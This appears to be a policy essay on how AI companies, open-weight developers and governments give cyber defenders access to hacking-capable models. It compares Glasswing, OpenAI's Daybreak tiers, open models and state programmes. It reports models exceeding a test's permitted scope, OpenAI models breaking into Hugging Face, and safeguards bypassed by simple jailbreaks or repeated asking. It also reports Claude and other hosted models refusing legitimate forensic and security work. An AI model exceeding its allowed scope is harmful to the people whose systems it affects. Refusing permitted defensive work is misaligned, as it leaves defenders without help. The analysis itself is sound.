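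AISI has since built harder tests and made some of them more realistic. According to OpenAI, models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the permitted scope of one in July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models broke into it in every completed run. This result greatly reduces the doubt AISI expressed in April about better-defended networks.

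The forecast that others would soon catch up has held up well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a Chinese model whose weights became public in November matched Mythos 5 on three new simulations. The first Glasswing partners therefore had about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model. That is long enough to help a company that can patch and update its own products, but short for software that people update once a year.

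### Whether outsiders could check the claims

At the launch, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Anthropic had found, so the company could not responsibly describe the rest. Outsiders had to take most of its claims on trust, and those claims also advertised its product. Carlini and colleagues accepted that withholding details made some claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic hashes of the unreleased reports, which work like fingerprints. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can compute its hash, compare it with the published one, and confirm that the company already had the report in April. Until then, they acknowledge, the hash proves nothing about the report's contents.

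The figures published in May are more informative. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had examined 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. In April, Anthropic had reported that its reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two measures differ somewhat, but the model's ratings look clearly less accurate in the larger sample.

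Some critics accept the findings but doubt that they required Mythos. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports that small open-weight models recovered much of the analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort's company, AISLE, has its own security product and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* replies that AISLE never showed a cheap model finding the same flaws when told only to search a large codebase. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, AISLE's report and another replication both left open the possibility that Mythos was better at building exploits.

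Epoch AI came to a similar view after collecting the public evidence. It found a clear jump in the ability to build exploits and an uncertain one in the ability to find flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, but Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked open-source library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Mythos Preview's more certain advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, both of which save people time.

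Mythos's jump in exploit-building is a good reason to keep it from attackers, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives it as one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release. But if older models could find most of the flaws, the chosen partners' head start in finding them came more from money and attention than from Mythos. Defenders outside the group could have started the same search with public models, as Anthropic urged them to in April.

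### Who gains from going first

All ten companies among the launch partners are American, and most are very large. The usual defence of this selection is that their fixes reach customers everywhere at no extra charge. This is convincing for Apple or Microsoft, but less so for a bank, whose systems mostly serve the bank itself. One bank in the programme used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which helped the bank and its customer but not banks without access.

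The June expansion answered part of this objection. Besides the new countries and industries, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). But location still matters, because under the October terms Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions against diversion are sensible, but they probably exclude some honest defenders because of the government they live under.

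The choice of partners also affects competition in the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access from the start. Palo Alto Networks later said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. A competitor without the best models might reasonably worry about losing customers.

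Anthropic's published criteria make the process fairer than it was in the spring. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can now qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, and can show public information about its services and evidence of recent work. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

Anthropic still has a great deal of control over firms that build on its models. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, so some of the firms that need its approval are its competitors. In April, it suggested that an independent body might be best placed to do this work in the medium term. In December, it was still making the decisions itself,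 though the US government joined the review for the top tier.

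## The case for wide access to verified defenders

OpenAI thought a company should verify who its users are instead of choosing them. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and let individuals apply by proving their identity. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

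### Why check users instead of choosing them

The case for a small group assumes that fixes spread to everyone, which is true only of shared software. No Glasswing partner will ever look at the order page the online shop wrote for itself, or at a clinic's badly configured server. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from late August, lists misconfigurations and excessive permissions among the weaknesses that have built up over years. Usually only the organisation that runs a system can fix these. Many of these organisations are small, the kind that looked most exposed in the AI Security Institute's April tests.

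A short head start is also an argument against selecting defenders slowly. OpenAI predicted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that many companies would soon offer cyber-capable models, some with open weights. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China either has such capabilities already or will have them in slightly less than a year. Independent researchers could not apply to use Anthropic's Mythos until October, and anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5 about a month later. That month was their head start, though it was somewhat longer if the newer versions of Mythos were better.

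OpenAI also argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. A request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from its maintainer or an attacker, so OpenAI looks at the account behind the request. An identity check can't show what somebody intends, and any vetting will sometimes admit an attacker or turn away a defender. But identity checks probably deter some misuse, because OpenAI already has the name of any verified user who attacks somebody.

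The main drawback of wide access is that it creates more accounts worth stealing, and thousands of individuals are harder to protect than 50 large organisations. OpenAI has tightened its rules as the programme has grown. In June it began requiring individuals using its most permissive models to turn on extra account protection, and since 1 September it has required every individual account in the programme to have a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in.

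### Getting in

Individuals verify their identity on OpenAI's website, while organisations request access for a whole team through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI compares its checks to the "know your customer" rules that banks follow, and wants to automate them over time so that access depends less on its staff's judgement. Government agencies go through the same vetting as commercial customers, a source told Axios (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026).

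Users who pass this check get existing models with fewer blocks on security work. Those who need more access must give further evidence that they are defenders, and OpenAI approves access to its specialised cyber models separately. Approved users also accept limits on how they use the models and make legal statements about their work.

OpenAI has published only rough user numbers. In April it said it was expanding the scheme to "thousands" of verified individuals and "hundreds" of teams. Even the low end of those figures is far above Glasswing's size at the time, although most of those users did not get OpenAI's most permissive model.

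### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI reorganised the scheme on 10 August into two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after its wider Daybreak security programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes an internal test of how often each version responds to requests for advanced, attack-like work, such as chaining several exploits.

| Access in August | What changes | Intended work | Advanced requests completed |
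|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | Nothing: full safeguards | General use | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | OpenAI removes the screening that blocks security requests | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks | Authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing | 95.0% |

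Blue barely differs from the public version on this test because it removes only one kind of safeguard, the classifiers. The model still has its trained refusals and will decline, for example, to run a penetration test on a live system. The widely available part of OpenAI's scheme therefore provides defensive help, and Blue will nearly always refuse requests for the most dangerous work.

The test does not show how well Blue handles ordinary defensive work. Hugging Face needed help analysing malware and reconstructing an intrusion, both of which OpenAI lists as uses for Blue. A test built from real incident logs would be more informative for a company in that position.

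OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company's safeguards still block even vetted users from stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. These bans are harder to enforce in Red, where the model completes 95% of attack-like requests, so OpenAI has to rely more on knowing who the user is and monitoring what they do.

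### Use that OpenAI cannot see

A provider can monitor only the activity it can see. Some business customers have zero data retention, so the provider does not keep their requests and answers, and will struggle to recognise an attack split into innocent-looking requests. Other customers use OpenAI's models through another company's cloud platform, where OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose of the work. OpenAI warned in April that access to its permissive models might be limited in both cases.

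This can also shut out honest defenders, such as a hospital that does not want an AI company to store its patients' records. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's spring action plan, includes "democratizing cyber defense" and "preserving visibility and control in deployment" among its five pillars, and for this hospital the two conflict.

OpenAI has since become more flexible. In August, both tiers became available to approved customers on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models. According to Amazon's announcement, reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Accelerate cyber defense with OpenAI and AWS* (2026), customers still have to enrol with OpenAI but do not have to share their data with it. If Amazon's classifiers flag a request, Amazon keeps it for up to 30 days, though customers may ask for zero retention. So OpenAI still checks who the user is, but Amazon does at least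 some of the monitoring.

### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

The scheme began with GPT-5.3-Codex, a general coding model, and an invitation-only programme for teams that needed something more permissive. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. This version of GPT-5.4 refused less security work and could analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps when a defender has only a suspicious file. OpenAI also gave it to the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

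At first, the specialised models differed from the ordinary ones mostly in which tasks they were allowed to do. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May for defenders of critical infrastructure, and said it was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Defenders without access to the specialised model couldn't get help with some tasks, but the ordinary model they could use was nearly as capable.

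That began to change with GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, which OpenAI trained to find zero-days and build exploits. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but did worse on a test of finding and writing up flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. Its clearest improvement was that it refused fewer requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

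OpenAI also expanded its partner programme that day. Axios reported in *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) that since June, approved security vendors had been able to use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products and services they sold. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) extended this arrangement to Blue and Red, and named partners including the consultancies Accenture and KPMG and the internet company Cloudflare. Partners use the models and pass the findings and fixes on to their customers, who get no direct access.

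GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is much more capable. In OpenAI's tests, it produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 in July with the same research setup, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Of the 948 vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, the top level of its risk scale and one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber.

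Few defenders could use GPT-6-Cyber at launch. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI gave it to a select group of approved Red customers and planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks. Organisations needed approval beyond their Red access and paid $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. That is slightly less than Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview.

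In November, OpenAI also let more organisations and individual researchers use Blue to test GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is built, for defensive work. The public version of Astra has restricted cyber abilities, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explained in September. Blue users still miss more than they did in the summer, because GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks.

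### The "defender's window"

OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint for governments published on 21 October, that defenders are in a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives them a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". It wants governments and AI companies to use this time to get advanced AI to defenders, before strong attack capabilities become widely available. It also asks governments to invest in cybersecurity and to require everyone who develops, hosts, deploys or uses frontier models to secure the systems they control.

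The August open letter, which Microsoft and Google also backed, calls on governments to expand trusted access schemes faster, especially for the suppliers of critical infrastructure. It says hospitals, water utilities and local governments should get capable defensive AI, authorised testing and practical help. It also asks AI companies to provide funding and training as well as access.

It is unclear how long defenders will keep their advantage. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* says they have it because they can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and because they can use frontier models while attackers rely on widely available open-weight ones. The second reason is a little optimistic, since attackers also jailbreak hosted models. OpenAI illustrates this period with a graph but notes that the curves are neither measurements nor a forecast. The AI Security Institute's estimate that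 open-weight models trail frontier models by four to seven months is a better guide.

On that graph, the window is the gap between the defences organisations have put in place and the capabilities anyone can get. An organisation with access to a frontier model therefore gains no protection from it until it fixes something. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a similar point about Glasswing. It describes restricted access as a kind of quarantine and argues that a head start is worthless if defenders waste it. The essay proposes a national effort to decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into usable tools, and distribute them widely.

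OpenAI also has a commercial reason to favour wide access. Shao reports that the company sees security products as an important way to increase sales to businesses. That motive is a reason to look at who has actually got access, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Four applicants

The two companies' schemes look quite different to a large bank and a small hospital.

| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
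|---|---|---|
| Large bank | JPMorganChase was a Glasswing launch partner in April | Seven large banks, including JPMorganChase, were among the first named participants in April |
| Lone researcher | Could not apply for Mythos until October; can now apply for Defense Access | Could apply through an identity check from February; can now apply for Blue or Red |
| Volunteer maintainer | Indirect help from April, through donations and partners' scans; can now apply for Defense Access | Same route as the researcher; selected projects also get code scanning, credits and expert help |
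| Rural hospital | Unlikely to qualify for Glasswing; can now apply for Defense Access | Can apply as an organisation, register for subsidised access, or hire a partner |

The bank would have done well under either approach. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks also appear on both companies' April lists. OpenAI published its list in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Microsoft reports in *From capability to responsibility* (2026) that it takes part in both schemes. The choice between a small group and wide access hardly affects firms like these.

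Wide access most directly helps lone researchers who have the skill to use such a model but no large employer. Under OpenAI's rules, they could get looser safeguards eight months before they could apply to use Mythos, although the models they got in February were much weaker than Mythos Preview.

A volunteer maintainer can pass the same identity check but may not have time to use the access it grants. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while independent maintainers are left to deal with what other people's tools find. This criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber but less so for Blue, which individuals can join. OpenAI's best answer is probably Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits in which experts check the model's findings and prepare patches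 before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that Patch the Planet covers 65 open-source projects, whose maintainers have accepted 458 of the 661 patches it has produced. These maintainers benefit without running the model themselves.

The rural hospital has a similar problem, and its equipment is often harder to patch. It was probably too small to be chosen for Glasswing. OpenAI would accept its application, but a hospital with one or two IT staff may have nobody to run security tests or act on the results. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to essential services and promised training, technical support and subsidised access through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Hospitals can register their interest but are not guaranteed a place, and OpenAI planned to spend the money over six months. For many hospitals, the realistic option is to hire a security company that already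 has access.

### Where the two companies have converged

Anthropic's and OpenAI's access policies have become more similar since April. Anthropic opened Mythos to individual applicants in October, and a month later OpenAI released its strongest cyber model to a small group it had selected. Both companies now have a broad tier for defensive work and narrower tiers for authorised attacks. Both also subsidise open-source security and rely on security companies to reach customers without direct access to the model. Google's similar scheme, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards.

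OpenAI's selection of the first GPT-6 Cyber users fits badly with its statement that nobody should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. But OpenAI had allowed for this in the same April post, where it wrote that more permissive models would need more restrictive deployment. In September, it also chose to offer Ukraine's government Daybreak access to protect civilian infrastructure. In practice, both companies check identities for moderately risky access and choose the recipients themselves when they think a model is dangerous enough.

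The two companies' programmes still differ in some ways. Individuals can apply for OpenAI's Red tier, but Anthropic accepts only organisations for Red Team Access. Anthropic also keeps the data of everyone in its programme by default, while approved OpenAI customers on Amazon's platform can request that none of their data be kept.

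## The case for open models that defenders run themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how to pick defenders, but in both schemes the company keeps the model and can change the terms of access. Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue, the programmer Simon Willison and the members of the industry group Open Secure AI Alliance think this leaves defenders too dependent on a few providers. They want defenders to have capable open-weight models on their own machines as well.

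### Why run the model yourself

Their main example is the July intrusion, when Claude refused much of Hugging Face's forensic work and the company turned to GLM-5.2. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Hosted models were refusing more and more security work, and Fable 5 would not even proofread Willison's article. GLM-5.2 and other Chinese open-weight models seemed to have no such limits, and users could probably remove any that existed with further training. So an attacker could get full help from an open model while a defender who relied on a hosted one could not.

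Trusted access has since narrowed this difference for defenders who sign up in advance. OpenAI, for instance, lists incident response among the uses of Daybreak Blue. But defenders can lose access without doing anything wrong. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*), and Anthropic suspended the model for every Glasswing partner. On 8 December, Anthropic announced that it would no longer let any customer use Claude to help break encryption. The US National Security Agency had reportedly been urging AI companies to limit this kind of research.

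Downloaded weights keep working whatever a company or government decides, and AISI counts this among the benefits of open models. It matters most to defenders outside the US, who have no say in American export rules. But they still depend on others to publish new models. In October, China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and on tools that find vulnerabilities automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. If China applied such rules to open-weight models, existing copies would still run, but they might be badly out of date within a year.

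Privacy is another reason to self-host. A security firm that investigates break-ins for clients may have promised not to share their data with anyone. Approved OpenAI customers on Amazon's platform can now ask for zero retention, which reduces this problem. But the data still leaves the firm's own systems, and some contracts and laws prohibit that.

Supporters also want models that outsiders can inspect. Anyone with the weights can test a model as often as they like, adapt it to their own systems, and be sure it is the same model they tested last month. But weights are harder to inspect than open-source software, because nobody can read billions of parameters line by line as a programmer reads code. The case for inspection is stronger for the programs around the model, which control what an agent may do and record what it did.

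### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia and the Linux Foundation announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance* counted 37 organisations at the launch. By late October, the list in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* had grown to about 120, including Hugging Face, JFrog (whose software the models had exploited), Mozilla, IBM, Siemens, Visa and the French AI company Mistral.

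Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are also members of the alliance, although all five had access to Mythos through Glasswing. The alliance's founding statement says defenders need both closed and open models. CrowdStrike (2026) said it joined because defenders have to be able to inspect, test and adapt the systems they depend on.

The members mostly contribute tools that surround a model. Nvidia offers some open models and data, as well as NOOA, a framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace. Microsoft's MDASH uses several agents to find flaws, debate them and prove which ones an attacker could exploit. Hugging Face contributes Safetensors, a file format that lets people load a model's weights without the risk of running hidden code. HPE is working on a way for agents to prove their identity, while IBM and Red Hat supply digitally signed patches.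 SpaceXAI has published the code of its coding agent and plans to publish the weights of its Grok models. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* explains that a working group is also drafting guidelines, called SAFE, for sharing information about AI incidents.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the October list, nor were Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese companies behind most of the leading open-weight models. This is awkward for the alliance because its founding example depended on a non-member's model. Until a member publishes a comparable model, defenders who follow the alliance's advice will often run Chinese ones.

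Google, OpenAI and Meta did sign a separate industry letter supporting open-weight models that July, but Anthropic had not signed it when Axios published *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Commercial interests explain some of these positions. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

The alliance asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It warns that blanket restrictions would weaken defence and leave everyone reliant on a few closed providers.

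### The same weights for attackers

An open-weight release gives attackers the same model as defenders, and nobody can recall it. AISI calls the risk from releasing a highly cyber-capable model's weights "persistent and irreversible".

The objection became more pressing in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but government testers have found similarly weak safeguards in other open models. AISI, for example, got past occasional refusals from DeepSeek's V4-Pro by asking again a few times.

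Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix some time before the fix reaches Firefox users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to attacks that succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing. An attacker who did this would not need to discover anything new.

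The alliance first replies that people can misuse closed models too. They can, but a hosted provider has a chance to respond, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Fable 5 after the June jailbreak. The alliance also wants to pair openness with strong safeguards, rigorous testing and fast repair. The safeguards are the weakest part of that plan because users can remove them from an open model.

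A better reply is that capable open models already exist. Attackers have GLM-5.3 whether or not a hospital uses it, so the hospital gains nothing by avoiding it. This is convincing as advice to defenders, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should publish the next, stronger model. The two sides often address different questions. Hugging Face's advice to keep a tested model ready for emergencies requires only models that are already public, whereas the alliance's demand for open *frontier* models requires new releases.

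The disagreement over new releases is mainly about who adapts faster. Delangue argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument seems right for a browser or cloud service that updates automatically. It is much weaker for a hospital, which may need months to patch a scanner even after a fix is available.

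### How far open models trail the frontier

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the newest open one and comparing their release dates.

| Test | Open-weight model | What it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
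| Simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Index that combines cyber tests | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The closed frontier at an earlier date | 6 to 7 months |
| Newer, better-defended simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4.5 months |

The first two results are from AISI's July study. Models had five attempts at each separate task and ten at the 32-step network attack. AISI trusts the network result less because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

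The third result comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Since January, open models have trailed by an average of only four months on Epoch AI's broader measure of capability, so they may be somewhat weaker at cyber tasks than at others.

Measuring the gap in months can understate the difference in ability when the frontier has just jumped. In July, the two governments' institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run their own code. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41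 on average.

AISI published the fourth and newest result on 8 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 attacked a small simulated company that followed basic security guidance and ran antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, these small differences mean little, and AISI calls the two models comparable.

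*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the test conditions. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI did not test how well the models develop exploits, the skill that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Neither model broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, in 12 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so in every completed run, so K3.1 Pro had caught up with June's frontier but was still well short of December's. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's frontier in 2027.

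The gap between frontier and open models gives defenders with trusted access a head start, but it handicaps defenders who use only open models against any attacker who has something better. The handicap matters less for reading logs after an attack, which does not require a model as capable as the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was much weaker than the models that attacked Hugging Face, but it could still make sense of what they had done. The handicap matters more when defenders are racing to find a zero-day before an attacker does, because a lag of several months could be decisive.

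### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a middle course

Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be a strong open model that was less able to find and exploit vulnerabilities but no worse at general programming. Before training the model, it removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful attempts.

The filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability modestly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the filtering and 33% for its predecessor. The filtering cut the gain over the older model from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. It looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test. The tasks the model lost were probably among the harder ones,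 but a single score from Moonshot's own test is not enough to confirm this.

A likely explanation is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Anthropic's experience supports this, since Mythos Preview became good at building exploits without specific training. AISI's result also suggests that the filtering gained little time, because K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 and refused none of AISI's tasks.

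Moonshot said it did not want to publish open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability, according to InternetUA. It appears to have kept to that, because closed models such as GPT-6 Astra were stronger. But K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model that AISI found to perform at the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, so Moonshot raised the cyber capability of the models anyone can download.

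Filtering is no better than a classifier at distinguishing defenders from attackers. Moonshot's test covered both finding flaws and exploiting them, and a maintainer who wants to check their own code needs a model that can at least find them. Defenders lost little if the model mostly got worse at exploitation, but the overall score does not separate the two skills. A skilled attacker could also try to restore the lost skills by training the model further on hacking material, which a small organisation is much less likely to have the time or expertise to do.

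Filtering has one advantage over refusals for people who run their own models. Attackers can remove refusals, while honest users may have to work around them in an emergency. With K3.1 Pro, everyone gets a slightly weaker model that rarely refuses, so an incident responder probably wouldn't have had the problem that Hugging Face had with Claude.

### What it costs to run one

Open models look cheap at published prices. Using the developers' advertised rates, AISI estimated in July that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for two Claude models. In December, each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

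But these prices are for using a model on somebody else's servers, which gives up some of the privacy and independence that self-hosting is meant to provide. Running one privately means paying for the hardware instead. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, as much as nearly a hundred ordinary laptops have. To run at a useful speed, the model needs that memory on specialised AI chips, and servers of this size typically cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A clinic that investigates one break-in every few years could not justify that expense.

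Renting a server for a few days is more realistic. The clinic's data would then sit with a cloud company, but no AI provider would screen the requests. Somebody would still have to set up and test the model before an attack, because it is hard to learn how during one. Smaller models are another option for routine work such as sorting alerts or checking code, and Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that look for vulnerabilities. For an organisation with one or two IT staff, the best arrangement may be a security firm that runs an open model for many clients. The clinic would again depend on an outside company, but it could choose from many more security firms than there are makers of frontier models.

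## The case for government-led distribution

A clinic with one IT worker can apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for access, or download an open model, but somebody still has to run the model and act on what it finds. Some researchers argue that governments have to organise help with this work for hospitals, water utilities and town councils. The August open letter on collective cyber defence asked governments to expand trusted access faster.

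### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report by Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), introduced the term "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Keeping a model from attackers can widen the gap between the two sides, but so can getting defenders to use one.

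The report offers AI developers three approaches, depending on how risky a capability is. Under Promote Access, they spread low-risk tools as widely as possible. Under Manage Access, they control who gets medium-risk tools and give certain defenders priority. Under Deny by Default, they restrict the most dangerous capabilities but still prioritize some defenders. A tool that sorts security alerts would suit Promote Access, while a model that builds exploits needs tighter control.

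Project Glasswing and OpenAI's scheme mostly manage access. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support restricting access to buy time, but object that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that most need it. That objection was fairer in June, before OpenAI set up its fund for essential services. But the fund covers only six months, and a hospital will need help for much longer.

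### How a water utility would get help

A small town's water utility might have old control equipment and no security specialist. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, and most had no reason to bother with such a utility. AI makes attacks easier, so obscurity now protects it less. Ee and Kraprayoon want a three-step programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US government's effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

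The first is triage, or choosing who needs help first. One way is to start with organizations that serve many others. A security company or cloud provider can pass a better tool on to all its customers, which may be the quickest way to help a hospital. Another is to consider the consequences of an attack, including how long recovery would take. A well-protected power grid may be running again within hours, whereas a damaged water plant could take days to restore, so the water utility would rank high. The government would also look for software and network devices that many sectors share, because fixing one of these products protects every sector that uses it.

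The second step is translation, or turning a model into a tool the utility can use. No utility should give an unfamiliar AI agent control of the pumps that supply a town's drinking water. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that US national laboratories provide digital twins, software replicas of control systems, so that developers can test tools without risking the real systems. Operators would then report what works in practice, and staff would keep control of critical decisions until the tool had proved reliable.

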